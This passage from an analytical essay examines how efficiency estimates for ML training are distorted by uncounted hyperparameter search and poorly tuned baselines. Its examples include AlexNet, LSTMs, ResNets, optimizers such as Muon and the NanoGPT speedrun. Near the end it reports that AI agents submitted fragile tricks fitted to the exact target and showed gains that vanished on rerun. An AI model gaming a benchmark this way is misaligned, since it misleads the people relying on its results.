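Another approach is to run one very large sweep and publish a formula fitted to the results. For *Predictable Scale: Part I* (2025), Li and colleagues trained 3,700 language models using nearly a million GPU-hours on H800 chips, about a third as many as the official training of DeepSeek-V3 took on the same type of chip. Their formula gives the best learning rate and batch size for a given model size and amount of training text.

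A developer who applies the formula does almost no search for these two settings. The shared sweep is not in the developer's log because it was run elsewhere, before the project began. Since the sweep did not produce a released model, it can be missing from every count of final runs and every project's development total.

*Once-for-All* applies the same idea to architecture. If a developer searches for and trains a separate network for each type of device, total compute grows in proportion to the number of device types. The paper proposes training one large network and then selecting part of it for each type, without further training. Nearly all the compute goes into the shared network, and each extra model needs very little. A fixed-score estimate that counted only the last model's compute would show an enormous gain in efficiency.

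A shared search saves the field compute only if it replaces enough searches that developers would otherwise have run. Suppose each project has a final run of 100,000 GPU-hours and would otherwise have spent another 40% on a learning-rate sweep, the same proportion as in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. A shared sweep of a million GPU-hours that made these unnecessary would have saved as much compute as it used after 25 projects. It would take many more projects if developers used the formula only as a starting point and still ran their own sweeps, or if most of them would have copied an older recipe anyway. For a developer the size of DeepSeek, a 40% sweep on a single model would take more than a million GPU-hours, so avoiding that one sweep would be enough to offset the shared one.

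## What old models gain from new tuning

The second bias in fixed-score estimates comes from comparing a well-tuned new model with a poorly tuned old one. Counting all search compute would not remove this bias, but researchers can measure it by retraining the old model with better settings and seeing how much of the gap remains.

### Different schedules in the AlexNet study

Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet with the learning-rate schedule from its original paper, which cuts the rate to a tenth every 30 epochs. They first used a stepped schedule for the later models too, and many of those models reached AlexNet's accuracy at 31 epochs, just after the first cut. For these models, the epoch count depended more on the schedule than on the architecture. Hernandez and Brown then smoothed the schedule for every model except AlexNet, which removed this effect. ResNet-50, for example, needs 8 epochs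 with the smooth schedule. If it was one of the models that had needed 31, the change cut its compute by a factor of 3.9.

AlexNet's figure is sensitive in a different way. The target, 79.1%, is AlexNet's own final accuracy, and its learning curve is almost flat by then, so stopping at epoch 62 would have changed the estimate a lot. Any tuning that raised the curve slightly could also have removed many epochs from AlexNet's total, whereas the later models reach the target early in training.

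Hernandez and Brown think 44 is too low, partly because nobody had optimized the later models for AlexNet-level accuracy. The smooth schedule weakens that point, since it already tunes those models for early learning. Their experiment with network size is better evidence. AlexNet was about the right size for its accuracy, but ResNet-50 was larger than that accuracy required. A scaled-down ResNet needed 2.1 times less compute to reach the target, or about 56 units instead of 118.6. That is slightly below GoogLeNet's 61.4, so the smaller ResNet would have set a record.

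The baseline AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown trained reached 79.0% top-5 accuracy, while the original paper reported 83.0%. They tested on a single crop from the centre of each image and did not know whether the original paper had done the same, so the difference may come from the testing. If the original recipe was better, it would have passed 79.1% before its last epoch, and the 44-fold estimate is too high. Possible corrections are around a factor of two in both directions, so it is unclear from the study whether the estimate is too high or too low overall.

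### Turning an accuracy gain into a compute gain

Most retraining studies report how accurate the old model becomes, not how much compute the new tuning saves. Estimating the savings requires plotting each model's score against its training compute and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same score.

| Training compute | Old model, copied settings | Old model, retuned | New model, tuned |
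|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 66% | 70% |
| 20 | 66% | 70% | 74% |
| 40 | 70% | 74% | 77% |
| 80 | 72% | 76% | 79% |
| 160 | 73% | 77% | 80% |

To score 70%, the new model needs 10 units of compute and the old one needs 40 with copied settings, so the new model looks four times as efficient. Retuning the old model cuts its compute to 20 units, so the new model then looks only twice as efficient.

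The retuned old model needs 40 units of compute to reach 74% and the new model needs 20, so the ratio is still two. But if the old model's curve with copied settings levels off at 73%, it never reaches 74%, and there is no finite ratio. Even the retuned model has not reached 80%.

The same gain in percentage points can correspond to different savings in compute. In the table, retuning adds four points at both 40 and 160 units of compute. But it halves the compute needed to reach 70%, and cuts the compute needed to reach 73% by a factor of four to eight, because the untuned curve is flatter at that score.

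Real estimates show the same pattern. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated halving times of 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy, 6.7 months at 80% and less than one month at 88%. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first guess is right. They explain that early models might need arbitrary amounts of compute to match the best recent ones.

Erdil and Besiroglu also use only the scores that the developers of old models first published. They leave out re-implementations because they consider the reported results unreliable and think newer software might help the old models. This is reasonable for measuring how practice has changed, but it combines the gains from new architectures with those from new training recipes. They cite one case in which the recipe mattered a great deal. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a neural network from 1989 and cut its error rate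 by more than half without using more compute or data.

### Retuned LSTMs

The LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. By 2017, researchers had published several newer designs that seemed to beat it. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared it with two of them, the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, a design found by architecture search. They gave all three networks the same number of parameters and the same automatic tuner.

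The table shows their results on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The score is perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, so lower is better. All the networks have 24 to 28 million parameters.

| Architecture | Earlier published perplexity | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (2014), 69.0 (2016) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
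| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

With new tuning, the LSTM went from last to first. Melis and colleagues consider a difference of 1.0 robust, so the LSTM's lead over NAS is real but small. They suspect the Recurrent Highway Network gained less because its developers had already tuned it more, though they can't rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM.

Some of the LSTM's gain since 2014 comes from changes in method rather than better hyperparameters. The 78.4 is from *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014), which applied dropout to LSTMs. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't just memorize the text. Melis and colleagues used a later form of dropout and also shared parameters between the network's input and output. Without the newer dropout, their best LSTM scored 64.5, and without the sharing it scored 63.2.

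Their results on a second text collection, Wikitext-2, isolate the effect of hyperparameters better. An LSTM with 24 million parameters scored 76.3 (lower is better) with the settings they had found for Penn Treebank, and 65.9 after they tuned it on Wikitext-2. The tuned Recurrent Highway Network scored 75.6 and NAS scored 69.8. If they had tuned only the two newer designs on Wikitext-2, the LSTM would have ranked last instead of first.

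The results were less striking on the third dataset, Enwik8. The LSTM and the Recurrent Highway Network almost tied, and neither matched the best published score for a Recurrent Highway Network. Melis and colleagues trained for only 14 epochs, about a tenth as long as the network's developers did, so their scores are not directly comparable with the published one.

These differences can greatly change a fixed-score estimate. Suppose the target is the Recurrent Highway Network's published score of 65.4. The 2014 LSTM finished far from that score and may never reach it, which would make the newer design's advantage infinite. The retuned LSTM passes the target even with 10 million parameters, scoring 59.6. The compute ratio would then be finite, though calculating it would also require the learning curves.

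Finding better settings for six hyperparameters of a four-layer LSTM took the tuner about 1,500 trials. Testing every combination of five values for each would take 15,625 trials (the paper gives nearly 8,000, apparently because it calculates 6^5 instead of 5^6). An estimate that counts only the final training run would include just one of the 1,500 trials.

### Retrained ResNets

ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, has served as a baseline for years, often with its original training recipe. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) presents three new training recipes for the same architecture. They use a different optimizer, a smooth learning-rate schedule, a different measure of error and more data augmentation, which alters or blends the training images to give the network more variety.

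| Recipe | Epochs | Width of training images (pixels) | Compute relative to the PyTorch recipe | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 90 | 224 | 1 | 75.3% |
| PyTorch software library | 90 | 224 | 1 | 76.1% |
| Short new recipe | 100 | 160 | 0.57 | 78.1% |
| Medium new recipe | 300 | 224 | 3.3 | 79.8% |
| Long new recipe | 600 | 224 | 6.7 | 80.4% |

The compute column follows from the number of epochs and pixels, since this type of network does about half as much arithmetic on a 160-pixel image as on a 224-pixel one. The two longer recipes gain accuracy partly by using more compute. The short recipe is better evidence of what tuning can do, because it beats the PyTorch recipe by two points with 43% less compute.

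This limits how much of the progress that Hernandez and Brown measured can come from architecture. They found a tenfold efficiency gain between ResNet-50 and EfficientNet at ResNet-50's accuracy. If ResNet-50 with newer tuning needs at most 57% of the old compute to reach that accuracy, the gain from changing the architecture is at most 5.7-fold, and the halving time is about a third longer. Whether the rest of the gain counts as progress depends on how one classifies better training recipes.

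EfficientNet, the newer architecture, still has a clear advantage. With the old recipes, EfficientNet-b0 slightly outperformed ResNet-50 with about a tenth of the arithmetic per image. When both architectures are trained with the long recipe, the larger EfficientNet-b2 matches ResNet-50's 80.4% accuracy with about a quarter of the arithmetic per image, and so about a quarter of the training compute.

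But Wightman and colleagues tuned the recipe for ResNet-50, so that comparison may be unfair to EfficientNet. EfficientNet-b2's own recipe takes about 350 epochs and reaches 80.1%, between the scores of ResNet-50 with the medium and long recipes. On that basis, EfficientNet needs between 3.5 and 7 times less training compute than ResNet-50.

Training both models with the same recipe does not guarantee a fair comparison. Wightman and colleagues showed this with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a newer Transformer-based classifier with about as many parameters. They worked hard to find the best recipe for each model, training both for 300 epochs with the same batch size.

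| Architecture | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

When ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are trained with the same recipe, the one it was designed for scores higher. DeiT-S's best result is half a point above ResNet-50's. That gap is probably not due to luck, since ResNet-50's accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points (one standard deviation) across 100 runs with different random starts.

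Wightman and colleagues publish 22 results from their search for the medium recipe, with different learning rates, weight decays and other choices. Those runs alone took about 22 times the compute of a single run with the recipe. Two of them differ only in learning rate, and raising it by a factor of 2.5 improved accuracy from 78.2% to 79.9%.

In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) started with ResNet-200, a deeper version of ResNet that scored 79.0% after the usual 90 epochs. Better training methods raised this to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture then raised it to 83.4%. The training methods therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the improvement. Each new run took 350 epochs, so it used almost four times as much compute as the baseline.

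With the old settings, the extra epochs lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 78.8% because the network began to memorize its training images. They helped only once Bello and colleagues added methods that prevent this. The largest single gain, 1.5 points, came from reducing an existing hyperparameter, the weight decay, whose old value was too strong in combination with the new methods. Tuning one hyperparameter at a time could easily have missed this.

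Bello and colleagues also built a family of resized ResNets and compared it with EfficientNet. At similar accuracy, their models were 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's TPU chips. This doesn't mean the ResNets needed less training compute in FLOP, because a model can run faster without using fewer operations. The comparison was at least fairly careful about tuning, since the researchers retrained the five smallest EfficientNets with a newer form of data augmentation and found no improvement.

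### LSTMs against Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues avoided the most obvious kind of unequal tuning between LSTMs and Transformers by running matched learning-rate sweeps. They compared the LSTM with a modern Transformer and with an old-style one with four later improvements reversed. For each model size in a sweep, they fitted a curve to the losses and took the learning rate at its lowest point as the best. They then used a line through these best rates to set the learning rate for every model size.

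Gundlach and colleagues did not sweep the other hyperparameters in the same way. They took most of the LSTM's settings from Melis and colleagues, who had tuned them for small text collections, and the Transformers' settings from recent scaling research and a 2025 university course. When they checked one of the inherited LSTM settings, dropout, they found that it hurt performance on their much larger web dataset. With the learning rate tuned in both cases, a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it, so they removed dropout.

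Loss here is the logarithm of perplexity. Gundlach and colleagues assume that no model can get below 1.9 on this text, and describe the rest as

loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−α)

where *C* is training compute. The exponent α is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. When the loss is 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At 2.5 above the floor, it needs 29 times as much.

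Because the LSTM's exponent is so small, slightly better tuning would greatly reduce the compute it needs. If tuning lowered its loss above the floor by a fraction *x* at every level of compute, the compute needed to reach a given loss would fall by a factor of (1 − *x*)^(−1/0.067). A 5% reduction in loss above the floor would cut compute by a factor of 2.1, and a 10% reduction would cut it by a factor of 4.8. A 13% reduction would close the 7.9-fold gap, and a 20% reduction would close the 29-fold gap.

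Removing dropout lowered the loss above the floor by 13%, from 4.6 to 4.0. If the fitted curve also holds for such a small LSTM, this one change had the same effect as about an eightfold increase in compute, which is as large as the whole gap at the easier threshold.

The Wikitext-2 experiment gives only a rough idea of how much the remaining inherited settings matter. There too, an LSTM started with settings meant for other text. Tuning the 10-million-parameter version on Wikitext-2 itself cut perplexity from 83.2 to 69.1, a drop of 0.19 in the loss. The same drop here would reduce the gaps from 7.9-fold to about 3.5-fold and from 29-fold to about 10-fold. That is probably generous to the LSTM, because part of the improvement on Wikitext-2 must have come from the learning rate and dropout, which Gundlach and colleagues had already dealt with. Tuning could therefore plausibly explain a factor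 of two or three, but explaining either gap in full would take a much larger improvement.

The growth of the gap is harder to explain by tuning. If poor settings increased the part of the LSTM's loss above the floor by the same percentage at every size, they would multiply both gaps by the same factor, and the second gap would still be 3.7 times the first. Tuning could explain the growth only if the LSTM's settings got worse as the models got larger.

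The LSTMs' learning rates may not have been the best ones. The tuning sweep covered networks up to 256 units wide, but the LSTMs went up to 384, so the rates for the four largest were extrapolated from smaller networks. The main runs also processed about 40 times as much text as the trials in the sweep, and the best rate for a short run may not be the best for a long one.

The 29-fold gap seems to rest on extrapolation. According to the fitted curve, the LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the harder threshold, but the largest LSTM's training run used only about 10^17 FLOP, based on a rough calculation from its size and amount of training text.

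The two Transformers differ much less in efficiency. The old-style one needs 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one according to the fitted curves, and 2.7 times as much according to individual training runs. By the second method, the gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer is also 5.9 times instead of 7.9. Yet when Gundlach and colleagues reversed the four improvements one at a time and multiplied the losses in efficiency, they got a factor of 3.55. They suspect that an old component does worse inside a modern recipe than it did alongside the parts it was designed for. Comparisons that swap in one old part at a time can therefore exaggerate progress, for much the same reason as comparisons with an untuned baseline.

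A small error in the LSTM's exponent has a large effect on the long-run estimate, because Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves from small models to the compute budgets of 2023. They varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The estimated total gain since 2012 then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, compared with their central estimate of 3,360-fold. If better tuning of large LSTMs narrowed the difference by a quarter, the estimated yearly gain would fall from 2.1-fold to about 1.75-fold.

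## Comparisons that fix the tuning budget

The retrained LSTMs and ResNets show how much poor settings can reduce an old architecture's performance. Optimizers allow a cleaner test, because researchers can swap one for another without changing the model, data or target. Any difference in how much training is needed then comes from the optimizer or from how well the researchers tuned it.

Most developers train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that scales each parameter's update according to the size of its recent gradients (a gradient gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error). *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten newer optimizers with the speedups their developers claim over AdamW. Eight of the ten claims are for a twofold speedup, which would count as one halving in a fixed-score trend.

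Weak baselines could explain much of the speedup claimed for new optimizers. Many comparisons trained AdamW with GPT-3's published settings, including a learning rate of 0.0006. Changing only that learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, as large a gain as developers claim for most new optimizers.

### Eleven optimizers, tuned separately

Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers. Some, like AdamW, handle each parameter separately, while others, such as Muon, Soap and Kron, treat each weight matrix as a whole. Muon evens out the update to a matrix so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. They trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on one, two, four or eight times the standard amount of text (about 20 tokens per parameter).

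The tuning had three phases. The first changed one hyperparameter at a time, trying every value on a list and adopting a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. This was repeated across all the hyperparameters until no change met that threshold. AdamW had eight hyperparameters to tune, including the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and warm-up length. On the smallest model, AdamW started at a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warm-up brought it to 3.282, and halving the batch size brought it to 3.263.

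They did this for every optimizer in six combinations of model size and amount of text. For most hyperparameters, one value worked well in all six, so in the second phase they retuned only the others, in six more combinations. AdamW had four hyperparameters that needed retuning, while Muon had only one, the learning rate.

Sweeps at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so in the third phase they predicted the best value of each sensitive hyperparameter *h* from the model's size *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

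h = α × N^(−A) × D^(−B) + β

To measure a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss. If Muon reaches a given loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

| Parameters | Source of the hyperparameters | Best speedup over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | Full sweeps | 1.4× |
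| 300 and 520 million | Full sweeps for the standard amount of text, partial sweeps for more | about 1.3× |
| 1.2 billion | Predicted from the smaller models | about 1.1× |

No optimizer came close to a factor of two. The claim for Soap held up best. Its developers had reported a factor of 1.4 after running a separate sweep for AdamW.

Even the 1.1 figure may overstate the gain, because it is measured in tokens and matrix-based optimizers do more computation per step. A good implementation can keep the extra time below 10%, but an overhead close to that would cancel the gain. On ten standard tests, the largest models trained with AdamW averaged 67.2% and those trained with Muon averaged 67.0%, so Muon's lower loss brought no visible benefit on these tests.

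However, the biggest drop with size, from 1.3 to 1.1, comes exactly where Wen and colleagues stopped sweeping hyperparameters and started predicting them. They checked the predictions only for AdamW, with a full sweep at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. If the prediction for Muon was worse, poor tuning explains part of the drop. Muon has only one sensitive hyperparameter to predict, which makes a large error less likely.

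### Rankings that change during training

The second main finding is that comparing optimizers before training ends can be misleading. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as it falls. Some optimizers improve quickly at first and then level off. Changing only the weight decay can also produce a faster start and a worse finish. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

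This matters for fixed-score estimates, which often record when a model first reaches the target score partway through a longer run, as the AlexNet study did. It is safer to train each model several times, with schedules of different lengths, and find the shortest complete run that reaches the target, but this takes far more compute than using a single run.

The ranking of optimizers also depends on the amount of training text. Muon was best at one to four times the standard amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. At 16 times, Soap beat Muon on both models tested. Some developers train on more than 50 times the standard amount, so a comparison at the standard amount can lead them to choose the wrong optimizer.

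### Muon at larger scale

Muon's developers and later users have made different claims for it. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, claims that it needs about 1.5 times fewer training examples than Adam, with less than 2% extra time, for a model with 124 million parameters. That is close to the 1.3 to 1.4 in the controlled comparison. The twofold claim comes from the developers of the Kimi language models, who have used a variant of Muon in one of their large models. Wen and colleagues object that the Kimi developers kept common hyperparameters the same for both optimizers, judged by unfinished runs and tested only the standard amount of text.

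A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), confirms the speedup of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. It then replaces weight decay with Hyperball, which holds the overall size of weight matrices fixed. The resulting optimizer, MuonH, is 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, and its lead grows with longer training. Hyperball starts slightly behind weight decay and overtakes it only as the learning rate falls, so a comparison halfway through training would have wrongly favored weight decay.

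The follow-up also trained models with 8 billion parameters on 159 billion tokens, and MuonH finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. Wen and colleagues had predicted, from curves fitted to smaller runs, that ordinary Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the same ratio of tokens to parameters. MuonH is a different method, so the new result doesn't refute that prediction. The result is weaker evidence than the smaller tests because the researchers chose the hyperparameters for both large runs by hand. In the sweep described above, two changes to AdamW's settings lowered a small model's loss by 0.035, nearly as much as the gap between MuonH and AdamW.

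Speedups may also shrink because developers adjust the learning rate wrongly as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) compared several rules for adjusting Muon's learning rate to the width of a network. Only one kept the best learning rate the same at every width, and it was not the Kimi developers' rule. A bad rule gives a large model a poor learning rate, so the new optimizer seems to lose its advantage.

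There are too few larger tests to determine how much of the speedup remains in the largest models. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup in the two papers is between 1.1 and 1.3 times, or about an eighth to three eighths of a halving on a log scale.

### Retuned optimizers for large batches

A similar dispute arose a few years earlier over large batches. A large batch shortens training by letting many chips share the work of each step, but it often needs new hyperparameters. Researchers proposed two optimizers for large-batch training, LARS in 2017 and LAMB in 2019. Each adds a separate rescaling of every layer's update to a standard method. LARS builds on momentum, which smooths the updates by carrying over part of the previous ones, and LAMB builds on Adam, the predecessor of AdamW.

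Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, tested whether the rescaling was necessary. They trained ResNet-50 with a batch of 32,768 images and allowed 2,512 steps to reach 75.9% accuracy, matching the best published LARS recipe. They tuned Nesterov momentum, a common variant of momentum, from scratch. Both methods reached a median accuracy of 75.97% over 50 runs. LARS passed the target in 35 runs and Nesterov in 34.

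Matching LARS with Nesterov momentum took a long series of searches. The published LARS code contained details that mattered a lot, such as leaving certain parameters out of the penalty on large weights. These details also helped Nesterov momentum, so a baseline without them would have made LARS look better for reasons unrelated to its layer-by-layer rescaling.

The shape of the warm-up was enough to reverse the ranking. The table gives median accuracy when only this shape changes.

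| Warm-up | Nesterov momentum | LARS |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 75.79% | 75.97% |
| Quadratic curve | 75.92% | 75.69% |

Only LARS reaches the target with the straight line, which the LARS recipe used, and only Nesterov momentum reaches it with the quadratic curve. In a fixed-score comparison, the losing method would have needed more steps in each case, and the difference would have seemed to come from the optimizer.

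LAMB's developers had claimed that Adam could not match it on the language model BERT at batch sizes above 16,384. Nado and colleagues got better results with Adam than with LAMB at the largest batch sizes, up to 65,536. They concluded only that the evidence for LARS and LAMB did not show an advantage over well-tuned standard methods. They did not conclude that the older methods are superior, because more tuning would probably improve either group of methods.

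### How the search can decide the winner

A fair comparison needs more than the same number of trials. Nado and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Choi and colleagues as showing that the way researchers tune optimizers largely determines how they rank. Adam's formula shows one reason why. Leaving out weight decay, each step changes a parameter by

−η × m ÷ (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, *m* is a running average of the gradient, *v* is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Most people leave ε at a tiny default. But if ε is much larger than √v, the formula becomes approximately −(η/ε) × *m*, so Adam behaves almost exactly like momentum with a learning rate of η/ε. The best Adam setting is therefore at least about as good as the best momentum setting if the search covers large values of ε together with large learning rates, but momentum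 can perform better if the search leaves ε at its default.

The range of values tried for each setting also matters. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay is about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for the optimizer Lion. Kron outperforms AdamW only with the stronger weight decay, so a researcher who used 0.1 for every optimizer to keep the comparison fair would have ranked Kron too low. On a 520-million-parameter model, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value eliminated its advantage over another optimizer, Mars.

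Two careful studies compared optimizers for language models at about the same time and disagreed about Mars and Muon. Semenov and colleagues found that Mars beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen's team attributes most of the difference to batch size. The most thoroughly tuned experiments by Semenov's team used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen's team used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, and Mars reduces that noise.

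The number of tuning trials can change which optimizer ranks higher, even when the search space is fair. Suppose optimizer A reaches a target with 100 units of compute, but only with 10% of randomly chosen settings. Optimizer B needs 120 units but works with 60% of settings. With three trials, A has a 27% chance of finding a setting that works and B has a 94% chance, so B usually ranks higher. With 20 trials, A's chance rises to 88%, and A usually ranks higher because it needs less compute.

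Which result is more useful depends on how often people will reuse the settings. If a trial takes about 100 units, the extra 17 trials take 1,700 units and save 20 units per training run, so the savings match the extra tuning compute after 85 runs. For someone who trains a model once on new data, B is the more efficient optimizer, although A looks more efficient if only final runs are counted.

### Rules of training-speed contests

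Contests such as DAWNBench and MLPerf rank entries by how quickly they reach a target score. These contests resemble fixed-score estimates but measure time instead of operations. Their rules differ mainly in how much tuning they allow before timing starts.

| Contest | Tuning allowed | Treatment of the search |
|---|---|---|
| MLPerf, closed division | Certain hyperparameters, any number of attempts | Not limited or timed |
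| AlgoPerf, external tuning | Twenty trials | Limited |
| AlgoPerf, self-tuning | Only during the timed run | Timed |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Almost anything | Not limited or timed |

MLPerf compares hardware and software systems, so its closed division is meant to keep the algorithms the same. Nado and colleagues report that entrants for ResNet-50 had to use either momentum or LARS and could tune only some of the hyperparameters, because the rules set the rest. The winners of the two most recent contests at the time both used LARS. This helped make LARS the standard choice for the task, although nobody had published a comparison with another optimizer at the same batch size.

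An MLPerf entry consists of five runs, at least four of which must reach the target. The organizers drop the fastest and the slowest and average the other three. Entrants had no explicit limit on how many sets of five they could try. The published LARS recipe reached the target in 70% of runs when Nado and colleagues repeated it, so a set of five would qualify about 53% of the time. An entrant who tried three sets would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one that qualifies, and the result would not include the extra runs.

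AlgoPerf either limits the hyperparameter search or counts search time as part of training time, and Wen and colleagues describe its results as broadly similar to their own. Matrix-based optimizers and methods that reduce noise, such as Nesterov momentum, were faster than AdamW. This suggests that the newer optimizers have a real advantage, though much smaller than many of the original claims.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

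The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The target is a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. According to Jordan, entrants may not change the data or use certain slow compiler options, but otherwise "anything and everything is fair game." They must also submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target, because results vary by chance.

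The first NanoGPT speedrun entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By late January 2025 the record was 2.9 minutes. The organizers then changed the timing rules, which raised the same entry's time to 3.0 minutes. The record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months (*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*). In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds, down from 79.7, from an AI research system built by Recursive.

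The record time halved about every two months over the first eight months, and has halved about every 13 months since February 2025. These figures track time rather than operations, but *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that a reduction in FLOP accounts for most of the improvement. That estimate is based on AI systems' readings of the record-setting entries.

Part of the early progress came from tuning. The second record, which combined a tuned learning rate with a better way of encoding word positions, cut the time from 45 to 31.4 minutes, a factor of 1.43. Introducing Muon then cut it to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26. If the learning rate had stayed at its old value until Muon was introduced, some of the first gain would probably have been credited to Muon.

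The gains also seem to shrink with model size, as in the optimizer comparisons. Jordan scaled the October 2024 recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched an earlier replication of GPT-2 for $233 instead of $576, cutting the cost by a factor of about 2.5. On the small model, that week's recipes were 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the original.

No record includes the compute spent finding it. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, used interviews and an AI model's reading of the code to estimate the human effort behind the first 82 records. It came to about 1,650 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. One contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and one worked.

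The interviews also allow a rough estimate of the development multiplier, *k*. One contributor spent about $3,000 on GPUs for 18 records, and another spent slightly more than $3,000 for eight. At $2 per GPU-hour, a two-minute run on eight GPUs costs 53 cents, so *k* is about 300 for the first contributor and 700 for the second, even though both worked mostly on a single GPU to save money.

*k* has probably risen over the life of the contest. METR estimates that a 1% improvement cost about $200 of labour in the early records and has cost about $2,500 since early 2025. Early contributors mostly imported techniques that other researchers had already developed. By the time those ran out, the final run had shrunk to about a fourteenth of its original length. Unless experiments came to use much less compute per dollar of labour, search compute grew as the final run shrank, and total compute fell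 more slowly than the record times.

### Records found by AI agents

AI agents have made the search much larger. By April 2026, METR had counted four recent records credited to them. People still work by hand, and *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), by three Yale students, describes dozens of failed experiments before a change that cut the record by 0.6 seconds.

The best-documented search by agents was on a separate speedrun track that fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of time. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents carried out about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. They reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

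An average run in this search took 1.4 GPU-hours, so the search used about 10,000 times as much compute as one run. The result improved on the human record by 2%, which saves about 0.03 GPU-hours per training run. It would take about 500,000 training runs to save as much compute as the search used. This comparison is harsh on the project, which was also a test of the agents, but it shows how little we can learn about the search from a record's step count.

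The agents also made some of the mistakes described in the controlled comparisons. They did not always retune the learning rate when they tried a new optimizer, and sometimes dropped promising methods as a result. Prime Intellect gives the example of Soap, which the agents gave up on in their first session, although a version of it was part of the final record. One agent stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling, when the ranking could still change.

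METR gave six agents up to $10,000 each to improve a speedrun record of 85.56 seconds. GPU time made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. The two best agents achieved real improvements of about 1.5% and 1%. Two older models seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the runs. With enough trials, some settings look better by luck. The speedrun's 1% limit on false positives applies to each submission, so someone who tests 100 useless changes can expect one to pass.

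The speedrun's maintainer judged some of the agents' other improvements too fragile to accept, including stopping as soon as the loss reached the target and freezing part of the network just before the end of training. Such changes reduce the compute needed to reach one exact score but may do little for any other model. A long search against a fixed target tends to find more of them, which makes the target a less reliable guide to general efficiency.

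In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compared 18 AI models as researchers on the same track, without internet access. Starting from 3,290 steps, the best agent reached 2,726 in 8.7 days on eight GPUs, or up to 1,700 GPU-hours. The latest human claim was 2,600 steps. The agents' ranking hardly changed when they were compared at equal numbers of experiments instead of equal hours, so the stronger agents did not win just by running more experiments. But two attempts by the same agent differed by about 54 steps after a day, and Prime Intellect usually continued only the best of at least three attempts. The 1,700 GPU-hours exclude the abandoned attempts.

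### What equal budgets leave open

The controlled comparisons differ in what they hold equal. AlgoPerf's external tuning gives every method the same number of trials, so it shows which optimizer is best after a limited search. Wen and colleagues kept tuning each optimizer until nothing helped, however many trials that took, and their result shows which is best when fully tuned. An optimizer that is hard to tune will do better in their comparison than in AlgoPerf's.

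Methods given the same number of trials can still use different amounts of compute. If one method trains for half as many steps as another, 20 trials of it take about half as much compute. A matrix-based optimizer may take longer per step, and a large batch may keep the chips busier. A budget in FLOP or GPU-hours would account for these differences, but it would also favor researchers who write faster code or stop bad trials early.

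Methods also differ in how many hyperparameters they have. With 16 trials, a researcher can test 16 values of one hyperparameter but only two values each of four. Muon has fewer sensitive hyperparameters than AdamW, so a fixed budget would favour it if only those needed tuning. But developers usually apply Muon only to the matrices inside the network and use a different optimizer for the other parameters, which adds a second learning rate. Wen and colleagues tuned the two learning rates separately and found that this helped.

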